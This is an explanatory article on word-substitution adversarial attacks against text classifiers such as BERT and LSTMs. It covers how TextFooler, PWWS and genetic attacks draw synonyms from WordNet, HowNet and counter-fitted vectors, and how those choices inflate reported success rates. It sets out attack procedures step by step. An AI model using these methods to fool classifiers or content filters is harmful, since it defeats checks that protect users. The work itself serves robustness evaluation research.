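# Where word-substitution attacks get their synonyms, and how that choice changes the reported success rate

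## What a substitution set is and how attack success is counted

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A word-substitution attack tests a classifier by replacing some of the words in a text with supposed synonyms and checking whether the label changes. If the replacements really are synonyms, the label should stay the same, so a change exposes a weakness in the classifier. Otherwise, the change may be little evidence of a weakness.

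The best-known attacks date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers have mostly measured them against classifiers built on LSTMs, neural networks that read a text word by word, or on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The attacks are still standard tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), for example, evaluates its method for detecting altered texts on four attacks from 2019 and 2020.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes the software library of that name, gives a five-word example. A BERT classifier labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

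### The parts of an attack

A word's substitution set is the set of replacements that an attack may use for it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack behind this example. TextFooler gets possible replacements from a collection of word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words near one another. This collection is its candidate source. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours above a minimum similarity. It then keeps only those that have the same part of speech as the original word and leave the text close to the original, as scored by a second model that measures sentence similarity.

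The search method determines which words the attack changes. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures how much the deletion lowers the score for the correct label, and starts with the word whose deletion lowers it most. If one of that word's replacements changes the predicted label, the attack stops. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. This is a greedy search because it takes the best available step and never undoes an earlier one. Genetic and particle-swarm searches instead keep a population of altered texts and recombine them.

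Papers often change several of these parts at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. TextFooler reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic search, but its advantage came from looser filters rather than its greedy search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by running both search methods under TextFooler's filters, against BERT on film-review sentences. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of inputs and the greedy search on 91.1%.

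Most published attacks take their candidates from one of four sources. WordNet is a hand-built database of English that groups words into synsets, sets of words that share one sense, and an attack takes the other words in the original word's synsets. HowNet labels word senses using a set of about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes, and an attack takes words whose sememes match those of the original. Counter-fitted vectors are word vectors adjusted to bring listed synonyms together and push listed antonyms apart, and the candidates are the original word's nearest neighbours. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from their context, and the candidates are the words it ranks highest for the original word's position.

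The same datasets also recur. MR and SST-2 contain single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses, all with positive and negative labels. AG News contains news items on four topics. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

### The size of the search space

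The search space is the set of altered texts that an attack can build from its substitution sets and that pass every filter, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) define it in *Searching for a Search Method*. If a text has W words and each word has T possible replacements, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

Each position offers T replacements plus the original word, the choices multiply, and the final subtraction removes the text in which nothing has changed.

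In the five-word review, most attacks leave stop words such as "by" and "the" alone, so three words can be replaced. With two replacements for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 altered texts. With 50 replacements for each, there are 132,650. If the sets differ in size, the count is the product of the number of options for each word, including the original word, minus one. Filters applied to the whole text will remove some of these combinations, so the formula gives an upper limit.

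Exhaustive search is infeasible for longer texts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most eight neighbours per word, but the median IMDB review still had 10^31 altered versions, and the review with the most had 10^271.

The definition assumes that the filters stay the same throughout the search, but in some attacks they change. The genetic attack of 2018 computed neighbours and language-model scores from the current altered text, so one swap could permit or forbid the next. Jia and colleagues objected that this makes the search space hard to define. They fixed the allowed replacements for each position of the original text in advance, which makes search spaces much easier to compare across papers.

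### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Researchers normally attack only the texts that the victim model, the classifier under attack, labelled correctly. The metric remains standard; for example, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports it on 1,000 sampled texts per dataset.

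Jin and colleagues report that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on 1,000 MR sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. The model was right on 860 sentences before the attack and 115 under it, so the attack made 745 correct answers wrong. The success rate is 745 / 860, or 86.6%.

Other ways of counting give other rates for the same experiment. Dividing the 745 changed answers by all 1,000 sentences gives 74.5%, which is the fall in accuracy. Counting every wrong answer at the end, including the 140 that the model got wrong without an attack, gives 88.5%. Jin and colleagues appear to use the usual definition, although they describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, which could be read as the 88.5% version. Their LSTM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 96.0% to 2.1%, and their reported success rate of 97.8% is that fall of 93.9 points divided by 96.0.

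*Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports both the drop in accuracy and the attack success rate in one table. On film-review sentences, synonym swaps lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the success rate was 52.0%. Both figures describe the same result, because 41.9 is about 52% of 80.7, but a reader who found them in separate papers could mistake them for different results. On Amazon reviews, the drop is about 35% of the clean accuracy, while the table gives a success rate just over 36%. A gap like this can arise when the swaps also correct some of the model's original mistakes, which makes the fall in accuracy smaller without reducing the number of successful attacks.

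Success also depends on whether the attack is untargeted, where any wrong label counts, or targeted, where only one particular wrong label does. With two labels, the criteria are the same. On AG News, a targeted attack meant to turn a sports story into a business story fails if the model predicts "world news", but an untargeted attack would count that as a success. So within one search space, the best possible targeted rate cannot exceed the best possible untargeted rate.

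A more recent way of counting success allows several tries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares K altered texts on stand-in models and counts a success if any of them changes the victim model's answer. If each text had an independent 30% chance, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. The gain is probably smaller in practice because altered versions of one text resemble each other, but a rate for K = 5 is still not comparable with a rate for K = 1.

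Many attacks also cap the share of words they may change. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) gives 10% and 20% as common choices. The TextAttack version of BERT-Attack, which draws its candidates from a masked language model, allows 40%. A 20% cap on the five-word review permits one change, which reduces the number of altered texts from 26 to six. According to *SAFER* (2020), the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of words an attack may change.

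A cap on the share of changed words also seems to make the search method matter more. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's word ranking with a random order while holding the share of changed words at 16.7%. Accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, so the success rate fell from 86.6% to about 21%. Yoo and colleagues set no cap, and a random order did nearly as well as the same ranking (53.4% against 54.0% for BERT on MR with WordNet candidates). Without a cap, a search that starts with unimportant words eventually reaches the important ones. The two studies used different filters, so the comparison is loose.

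### Why a larger search space helps, and when it may not

An exhaustive search tries every text in the search space and succeeds if any of them changes the label. Adding a candidate to a substitution set or loosening a filter can only add texts to that space. With such a search, the attack still succeeds on every input where it succeeded before and may succeed on more, so the success rate can never fall.

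Adding bad synonyms raises the success rate as readily as adding good ones, which is the basic reason to distrust a comparison between attacks whose candidate sources differ in size. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) attributes the high success rates of its HowNet attacks to the larger number of substitutes that HowNet provides.

Since nobody can try 10^31 texts, published success rates come from partial searches and are lower bounds. Jia and colleagues count a model as robust on an input only if it classifies every text in the space correctly. The share of inputs that meet this standard is the model's robust accuracy. A greedy or genetic attack can only overestimate it, because a failed search does not show that no label-changing text exists. Their own method instead carries upper and lower bounds through the layers of the network to prove, for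 some inputs, that no combination of swaps can change the answer. *S-GBT* (2026) also requires robustness to all combinations of swaps.

The guarantee does not hold for greedy search. Ivgi and Berant illustrate a case in which the best first swap lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and the second-best lowers it to 0.65. Two altered texts would push the probability below 0.5 and change the label, but only the 0.65 text leads to them. Greedy search takes the 0.60 text and misses both. If the candidate that produced the 0.60 text were removed, the search would move to the 0.65 text and have both label-changing texts within reach, so the larger search space turns a likely success into a failure.

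Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved a weaker result. Under simplifying assumptions, the attack's objective is submodular for some classifiers, which means that each swap adds less the more swaps have already been made. Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best attainable value. But 63% may not be enough to change the label, and greedy search can do worse in a larger space without violating the bound. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) notes that population-based searches slow down in large spaces and settle on local optima, which are texts that no small change improves.

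Greedy search does miss successful attacks that the substitution set allows. On Yelp reviews, with BERT as the victim model and counter-fitted candidates, Yoo and colleagues got a 33.7% success rate from a greedy search with TextFooler's ranking and 47.2% from a particle-swarm search of the same space, which used roughly a hundred times as many queries. Still, greedy attacks usually succeed more often when more substitutions are allowed. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter, BERT's accuracy under attack fell on all four datasets they tried, for instance from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR.

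### What makes an altered text valid

A changed label is meaningful only if the altered text is a fair test. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) requires the altered text to keep the original's meaning, add no grammar errors, share most of its words with the original and look natural. Jin and colleagues add that people should still give it the original label. Morris and colleagues show how a text can fail by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar.

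A substitution that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct label. In reviews, substitutions often change the meaning but not the label. Replacing "actor" with "director" in the five-word example leaves the review positive, though it now praises a different person. "Spotless performance" is slightly odd English, but few people would read it as negative.

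The attack success rate does not directly measure whether readers would still give an altered text its original label. Attacks use automatic filters in place of human judgement. The validity rate is the share of successful altered texts to which readers still give the original label, and only people can supply it. Ivgi and Berant found a film review altered by TextFooler in which "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling". A classifier that labels the new sentence negative is correct, but its answer counts as an error in the attack success rate.

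## Building candidates from WordNet and HowNet

Lexicographers built WordNet and HowNet by hand, so an attack that uses them starts from human judgements about meaning. The attack still needs a procedure for turning an entry into a set of substitutes. Small choices in that procedure add or remove candidates, and some of the added candidates are plainly wrong.

### Looking up a word in WordNet

WordNet groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, called synsets. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. "Story" shares one with "tale" and "narrative", another with "fib", and a third with "floor" and "level". Synsets can also contain phrases.

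"Movie" has only one sense in WordNet, and its synset has ten members: movie, film, picture, moving picture, moving-picture show, motion picture, motion-picture show, picture show, pic and flick.

The attack first fetches the word's synsets. OpenAttack, a library of text attacks, and TextFlint, another toolkit, pass the word's part of speech along with the word. This keeps "shoot", which WordNet lists with the verb "film", out of the candidates for the noun "film". It makes no difference for "movie", which is only a noun. The attack then pools the members of all the synsets and removes the original word, which leaves nine candidates for "movie".

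Five of the nine are phrases. An attack can insert phrases whole, discard them or shorten them. OpenAttack keeps only the first word of each, so "motion picture" becomes "motion" and "moving picture" becomes "moving". After it removes duplicates, eight candidates remain: film, picture, moving, moving-picture, motion, motion-picture, pic and flick. Discarding the phrases would have left only film, picture, pic and flick, which are all good synonyms. A careful writer would not use any of the four that shortening adds.

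*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) contains examples of the same fault from its own attack and its baselines, all of which use WordNet. In one film review, "I gave this movie 1/10" becomes "I gave this motion 1/10". In another version of the same review, "makes no sense" becomes "makes no mother". WordNet lists "mother wit", not "mother", as a synonym of "sense".

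The last step is to restore the inflection. WordNet stores base forms, so an attack has to reduce "movies" to "movie" before the lookup and turn "film" into "films" afterwards. OpenAttack doesn't restore the inflection, so it would replace "movies" with "film". It also removes the original word from the candidates by comparing spellings, so "movie" stays in the list as a supposed synonym of "movies". In a similar error among Ren and colleagues' examples, "not based completely on a true story" becomes "not found wholly on a true level". The verb "found" is a fair synonym of "base", but the sentence needs "founded".

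### Words that WordNet cannot serve

WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it leaves out pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and articles. Some of these words are spelled the same as a noun in WordNet, so a lookup that ignores part of speech can return "inch" for "in" or "iodine" for "I". OpenAttack avoids this by returning no substitutes for words outside the four classes. It also excludes "be", "is", "are" and "am", but not "was".

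Proper nouns are a larger gap, because they often identify the topic of a news story. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* points out that WordNet has no synonyms for many of them. The exceptions are mostly famous people and places. Some ordinary nouns, such as "pie", have no synonyms in WordNet either. The substitution set for these words is empty, so the attack has to change a different word.

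### How PWWS uses the list

Ren and colleagues call their attack PWWS, after the "probability weighted word saliency" in their title. For each word of the original text, PWWS tries every WordNet candidate and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Call that fall ΔP. PWWS also measures the word's saliency S, the fall in the same probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. It then ranks the words by

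score of word i = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ,

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. PWWS makes the chosen replacements in order of score until the label changes.

The candidate list affects this ranking more than the method's name suggests. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they are small, and the softmax turns them into similar weights. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero. The ranking therefore depends mostly on ΔP, and a bad candidate that happens to produce a large ΔP can move its word to the top.

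PWWS also chooses a single replacement for each word before it starts to change the text. A larger substitution set therefore helps only if one of the added candidates beats the previous best for that word. PWWS never tries a second choice that might have worked better in combination with other swaps.

On IMDB film reviews, PWWS lowered the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 84.9% to 2.0%, a success rate of 97.6%, while changing 3.4% of the words. A baseline that picked replacements at random from the same WordNet lists lowered accuracy to 37.8%, though it changed 17.8% of the words. So the lists alone were enough for a success rate of about 55%, and PWWS's search accounted for the rest. PWWS did much worse on AG News, where it lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 90.6% to 56.7%, a success rate of 37%.

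Ren and colleagues also asked six crowd workers to label original and altered texts. The workers were right on 93% of the reviews altered to fool a convolutional network and 98% of the unaltered ones. This suggests that the alterations rarely changed the correct label, but it is weak evidence that the synonyms were good, since a few bad swaps in a 300-word review can leave its overall verdict unchanged.

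### The named-entity rule

PWWS has a separate rule for named entities, such as the names of people, places and organisations. It collects the entities in the dataset, excludes those that occur in texts with the same correct label as the input, and picks the most frequent remaining entity of the same type as the original, so a place name can only replace another place name. PWWS adds this entity to any synonyms WordNet has for the word.

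Ren and colleagues describe the resulting change in meaning as slight, but the rule selects entities by their association with other labels. In a sports story, it could replace a football club with a software company, since both are organisations, and the new name would be real evidence for moving the story towards "technology".

Their own example shows how far this can go. PWWS changed a negative film review with a single replacement, "7" for "1/10", so that the reviewer now writes "I gave this movie 7!" The network had been 82.8% confident that the review was negative and became 89.8% confident that it was positive. The rest of the review is still hostile, and most readers would probably still call it negative. Even so, a rating is about the plainest evidence of opinion that a review can contain, and no thesaurus would offer 7 as a synonym of 1/10. (The number 7 can hardly be absent from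 every negative review, so the program is presumably looser than the written rule.)

The rule also requires the attacker to have a labelled dataset, so TextAttack leaves the rule out of its version of PWWS. That version also does not change stop words or change the same word twice. PWWS results from TextAttack and from the original program therefore come from different substitution sets, although papers use the same name for both.

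### HowNet and the sememe rule

HowNet contains more than 100,000 English and Chinese words and labels each sense of a word separately with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. It has no lists of synonyms, so an attack has to infer them from the sememes.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* uses an exact match. If M(s) is the set of sememes attached to a sense s, one word may replace another when the first has some sense s and the second has some sense t such that

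M(s) = M(t).

Two words are exchangeable if the labels for one sense of each match, even if their labels are quite different overall. The rule does not account for which sense the sentence uses.

The procedure selects content words, mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and reduces each to its base form. It then finds words that match under the sememe rule, keeps those with the same part of speech, and gives the replacement the original word's inflection. If "scream" and "shout" had a sense with identical labels, for example, the procedure would reduce "screamed" to "scream", find "shout", and insert "shouted" into the text. The experiments also excluded replacements missing from the victim model's vocabulary. Otherwise, some swaps would amount to deleting the original word, because the model would process the replacement as an unknown word.

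Matching words by their HowNet sememes gives far more candidates than WordNet, with an average of 11 to 14 per word against about three. HowNet also covers kinds of words that WordNet neglects, including proper nouns. The paper argues that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, and that the method therefore avoids the merely related words that other sources let in. This holds only if the sememes are specific enough to separate one meaning from another. With about 2,000 sememes to describe everything, those assigned to a sense may place it in a category, such as food, without distinguishing it from other members. The method then treats all the words that share those sememes as synonyms.

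Replacing the same word more than once makes the problem worse. If A matches B in one sense and B matches C in another, A and C may have nothing in common. An attack that allows repeated replacements might change A to B and then B to C, which is a good reason to forbid them.

TextAttack downloads a file of precomputed candidates and looks them up by word and part of speech, instead of applying the sememe rule during an attack. It discards phrases and copies the capitalisation of the original word. The lookup does not reduce words to their base forms, so an inflected word gets candidates only if the file has an entry for that exact form.

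### Combining the two databases

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines WordNet and HowNet candidates into one substitution set. The attack first checks whether a word and the next word form a phrase with synonyms in WordNet. If they do, it uses those synonyms instead of looking up the two words separately, so "high school" can become "secondary school" but not "tall school".

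If the word pair has no synonyms, the attack pools the first word's candidates from WordNet and HowNet and keeps those with the same part of speech. For a named entity, it adds the most frequent entity of the same type from outside the correct class, much as PWWS does. In a targeted attack, it instead uses the most frequent entity from the target class, which adds evidence for the label the attacker wants. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, describes the same candidate rules with a slightly different search.

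Yang and colleagues accept a HowNet word as a candidate if it shares at least one sememe with the original, a looser rule than requiring an exact match. They give "apple" as a word whose sememes include "fruit" and "computer". Under their rule, any noun labelled "computer" could replace it, whatever that noun's other labels. Every exact match also passes this test, so the looser rule can only enlarge the candidate set, and probably by a lot. About 2,000 sememes cover more than 100,000 words, so the average sememe must apply to at least 50 words across Chinese and English.

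To measure what HowNet adds, Yang and colleagues ran the same search twice without the phrase rule, first with candidates from WordNet and then with candidates from both databases. The search could change up to 20 words per text. The highest possible similarity score is 1. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

| Dataset and victim model | Success, WordNet only | Success, both databases | Words changed | Similarity |
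|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based network | 95.6% | 100% | 4.50 → 2.07 | 0.992 → 0.995 |
| AG News, word-based network | 85.8% | 92.8% | 4.82 → 4.16 | 0.893 → 0.903 |
| AG News, character-based network | 80.7% | 92.2% | 4.39 → 3.41 | 0.935 → 0.942 |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-based network | 70.3% | 90.1% | 2.78 → 1.85 | 0.818 → 0.797 |

Adding HowNet raised the success rate in every case and reduced the number of changes. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two databases complement each other. On Yahoo! Answers, however, similarity fell although the attack changed fewer words, which suggests that each HowNet swap moved the text further from its original meaning. Similarity may also have fallen partly because the larger set let the attack succeed on harder texts, which may have needed more drastic changes. All three measures are automatic, so they cannot show how many of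 the extra successes a reader would accept.

When Yang and colleagues added the phrase rule, the success rate on Yahoo! Answers fell from 90.1% to 88.6% and similarity rose from 0.797 to 0.802. Both changes are to be expected, because the rule replaces two words' separate candidates with a shorter list of better ones. The phrases are not always synonyms, though. Their attack replaces "New York" with "Empire State" in a news report filed from the city, and they offer "data mining" as a substitute for "machine learning".

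Their examples also show PWWS applying its entity rule one word at a time, turning "Alfred Hitchcock" into "Lee Lee". In a question about President Bush, it replaced "Bush" with "Equine", presumably also through the entity rule. For the same question, the combined attack used "Dubyuh", a nickname that WordNet lists.

Success rates borrowed from other papers can mislead, as Yang and colleagues' rerun of PWWS shows. They report a success rate of 75.5% against a character-based network on AG News. Ren and colleagues' accuracies for the same attack and dataset, on a network of the same general design, imply 37.2%. Both papers used WordNet, so the name of the candidate source does not explain the gap.

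### Using HowNet in Chinese

HowNet describes Chinese and English words with the same sememes, so an attack can find replacements in Chinese without translation. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) used HowNet to adapt English attacks to Chinese classifiers.

Chinese text has no spaces between words, and one word may have several characters. Liu and colleagues therefore first used a program called Jieba to divide each text into words, because otherwise the attack might replace one character in the middle of a longer word. They then took the five HowNet words whose sememes were most similar to those of the original word. Unlike the exact-match rule, this method can give five candidates to a word with no close match, however distant those candidates are.

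One study compared HowNet with a masked language model and two sources specific to Chinese: characters with the same pronunciation and characters that look similar. A combined attack tried all four sources. Every attack used the same greedy search on 500 texts per dataset, with and without a filter that required a sentence similarity above 0.9.

The first victim model was a BERT classifier of shopping reviews. Liu and colleagues describe the second, a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT), as an entailment model. But its data have topic labels such as sport and culture, and in TextAttack's Chinese tutorial a Chinanews model of this kind sorts headlines by topic. The table gives success rates.

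| Candidate source | Reviews, no similarity filter | Reviews, with filter | News, no similarity filter | News, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.2% | 56.5% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Same pronunciation | 74.1% | 49.6% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Similar appearance | 43.2% | 31.0% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| All four | 96.0% | 87.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

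On the reviews, HowNet had the highest success rate of the four separate sources, but it also lost the most to the filter, which removed nearly a third of its successes, compared with about a tenth for the masked language model. Many of HowNet's successes evidently came from texts that were no longer close to the original.

The filter made almost no difference to any source on the news data, and one likely reason is text length. The TextAttack tutorial sets the filter to skip texts shorter than 15 words, and the 20 headlines in its sample run average 9.3 words. If Liu and colleagues used the same setting, the filter would seldom have applied to the news data.

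Four volunteers then read 30 altered texts from each attack, all made with the filter on. They rated, from one to five, how well the original label still fitted and how fluent the text was. For the reviews, HowNet substitutions scored lowest on both, with 2.94 for the label and 2.69 for fluency. The masked language model's substitutions scored 3.41 and 3.70, and swaps of characters with the same pronunciation scored 4.44 and 4.31.

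Liu and colleagues explain the high success and low quality by noting that most models withstand common synonyms, so the swaps that succeed are often distant and unusual. An attack thus tends to select the worst entries in its substitution set, and a rule that always supplies five candidates gives it plenty to choose from. The sample is small, and the exact-match rule might have done better, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that sememes exclude words that are merely related.

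## Building candidates from counter-fitted word vectors

A lookup in WordNet or HowNet can return no candidates, whereas every word in a collection of word vectors has a nearest neighbour. The attack can also set a cut-off on the distance between a word and its neighbours. However, close neighbours in an ordinary collection may be antonyms.

### Why antonyms are close neighbours

GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, comes from counts of which words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. This puts "film" near "movie", but it also puts "expensive" near "inexpensive", because people use both words to describe things like hotels, phones and meals.

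*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive": pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced and inexpensive. The five for "east" are west, north, south, southeast and northeast. An attack using these lists could turn a complaint about an expensive restaurant into praise for an inexpensive one, in which case a change in the classifier's prediction would be correct.

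Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting for dialogue systems, not for attacks. They wanted a system to recognise "pricey" as another word for "expensive" without also accepting "cheaper". Their method adjusts pretrained word vectors to fit lists of synonym and antonym pairs.

### The counter-fitting objective

The method measures the distance between two words as

d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w),

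which is 0 when their vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It then minimises the sum of three penalties. In the formulas below, a prime marks an adjusted vector.

The antonym-repelling term adds up, over all listed antonym pairs,

AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1.

A pair adds to this penalty until its vectors are at right angles, and nothing after that. The synonym-attracting term adds up, over all listed synonym pairs,

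SA = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0,

so it pulls synonyms together until they point in the same direction. The space-preserving term covers every word i and each word j that was within a distance of 0.2 of it in the original vectors:

VSP = Σ max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j)).

This term penalises old neighbours that have moved apart. It does not penalise words that have moved closer together. The full objective is

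C = k₁AR + k₂SA + k₃VSP,

and Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. Minimising it takes 20 passes of gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly moves each vector a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. The whole run takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

### One step with invented vectors

Suppose that "expensive" has the vector (1, 0) and "inexpensive" has (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, their cosine is 0.6, and their cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the antonym list contains the pair, its penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

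For vectors of length one, the gradient of this penalty with respect to u is w − cos(u, w)u. That gives (0, 0.8) for "expensive" and (0.64, −0.48) for "inexpensive". With a step size of 0.25, the new vectors are

expensive: (1, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 0.8) = (1, −0.2)

inexpensive: (0.6, 0.8) − 0.25 × (0.64, −0.48) = (0.44, 0.92).

The example also includes three words that appear on neither list: "overpriced" at (0.995, 0.1), "actor" at (−1, 0) and "director" at (−0.96, 0.28). They do not move in this step because the space-preserving term is still zero, since nothing had moved when the step began.

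| Pair | On a list? | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| expensive, inexpensive | Yes, as antonyms | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| expensive, overpriced | No | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| actor, director | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the next step, the space-preserving term will pull "overpriced" towards "expensive", because the two have drifted apart. Counter-fitting can therefore correct pairs that no list contains. But nothing moves "actor" and "director" apart. They started close together because people write about them in similar ways, and they stay close, so an attack would still offer "director" as a synonym of "actor".

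### The word lists and the measured gain

The synonym pairs came from PPDB 2.0, a large database of paraphrases that labels the relation between two expressions. Mrkšić and colleagues took its "equivalence" pairs as synonyms and its "exclusion" pairs as antonyms. They also took antonyms from WordNet, counting two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed, but did not use its synonyms.

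Counter-fitting used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Each pair involves two words, so the average word has about 0.8 listed synonyms. An attack that retrieves eight or 50 neighbours for a word must therefore get most of them from the original vector geometry, which places words close together when they appear in similar contexts.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated for similarity by people who were told to ignore mere association. The score is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the vector similarities. Counter-fitting raised it from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a collection of vectors already trained on paraphrases. The average human rater scored 0.78 against the combined ratings.

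Most of this gain came from the antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's score to 0.52 and Paragram's to 0.74, while PPDB's synonyms alone raised GloVe's only to 0.46 and slightly lowered Paragram's. Counter-fitting is therefore better at keeping antonyms out of a word's neighbours than at ensuring that those neighbours are synonyms. Chiang and Lee later found the same pattern in attack candidates, with no antonyms and very few synonyms among 30 neighbours.

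The corrections to individual word pairs also show why a better SimLex-999 score does not necessarily mean better substitutes. Among the worst errors in the Paragram vectors, counter-fitting fixed "sunset" and "sunrise", which had been too close, but not "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride". It also fixed "cat" and "lion", which had been too far apart. People rate a cat and a lion as fairly similar, but that does not make "lion" an acceptable replacement for "cat". In the counter-fitted GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "British" were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", and those of "expensive" still included "afford".

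Papers often call the resulting collection "counter-fitted GloVe", as Yoo and colleagues do, but the high-scoring file in Mrkšić's code repository comes from Paragram. TextFooler probably uses this file, since Jin and colleagues say their vectors have the best SimLex-999 results. Two attacks described as using counter-fitted vectors may therefore have different neighbour lists, even with the same limits, so anyone replicating an attack needs to know which file it used.

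### Candidate selection in the genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built their genetic attack on counter-fitted GloVe vectors. It makes each change in four steps:

1. Choose a word of the current text at random, leaving out common articles and prepositions. A word's chance of selection is proportional to its number of neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
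2. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours and discard any beyond that distance.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, score how well it fits the context with a language model, and keep the best four.
4. Keep the one that most raises the victim model's probability for the label the attacker wants.

For vectors of length one, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 equals a cosine similarity of 0.875. The limit can leave a word with fewer than eight candidates. If it leaves none, the attack never selects that word.

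The language model ranks candidates only against one another, so the attack keeps the best four even if they all fit badly. If a word has four neighbours or fewer, this step removes nothing. It also does little to protect meaning, because an antonym usually fits a sentence as well as the original word. The attack therefore depends on counter-fitting to keep antonyms out.

In one altered film review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters", which are good replacements. But "the one part I considered slightly funny" became "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which needs "as" after "regarded". These and a few similar changes moved the classifier from 78.0% confidence in the negative label to 59.8% confidence in the positive one.

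With changes limited to 20% of the words, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM. A greedy version of the same four steps, without a population of texts, succeeded on 52%. Both used the same candidate rules, so the difference came from the search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also uses genetic search, evolving a population of altered texts using only the victim model's inputs and outputs.

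The genetic attack works from the current text, so it can replace the same word twice. The distance limit then applies to each replacement but not to the total change in meaning.

### Candidate selection in TextFooler

TextFooler starts with up to 50 neighbours for each word, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both values by experiment, and note that allowing more neighbours or lowering the minimum would make the candidates more varied but less similar to the original word.

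TextFooler checks sentence similarity with a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. This check can reject a word that fits the grammar but changes the meaning. The genetic attack instead ranks candidates with a language model, which is not designed to reject such words.

If several candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one whose text is most similar to the original. If none do, it picks the one that lowers the model's score for the original label the most, even if another candidate is a much closer synonym. In a text that needs five swaps, the first four therefore only have to exceed the minimum similarity, and TextFooler chooses by similarity only at the fifth.

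TextFooler visits each word once, so unlike the genetic attack, it cannot replace a word it has already replaced. But the text as a whole could still drift. Jin and colleagues explain that TextFooler compares each altered text with the original, but their written algorithm compares it with the current version, which already contains the earlier swaps. A program that followed the algorithm would apply the limit to each swap separately, so small shifts could add up to a large one.

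### From neighbour lists to fixed sets

An attack can look up neighbours as it goes, but a defence guaranteed to withstand every possible swap needs a complete list of swaps first. Jia and colleagues made such a list from the genetic attack's neighbours. For each position i in a text x, they defined a set S(x, i) containing the original word and its permitted replacements.

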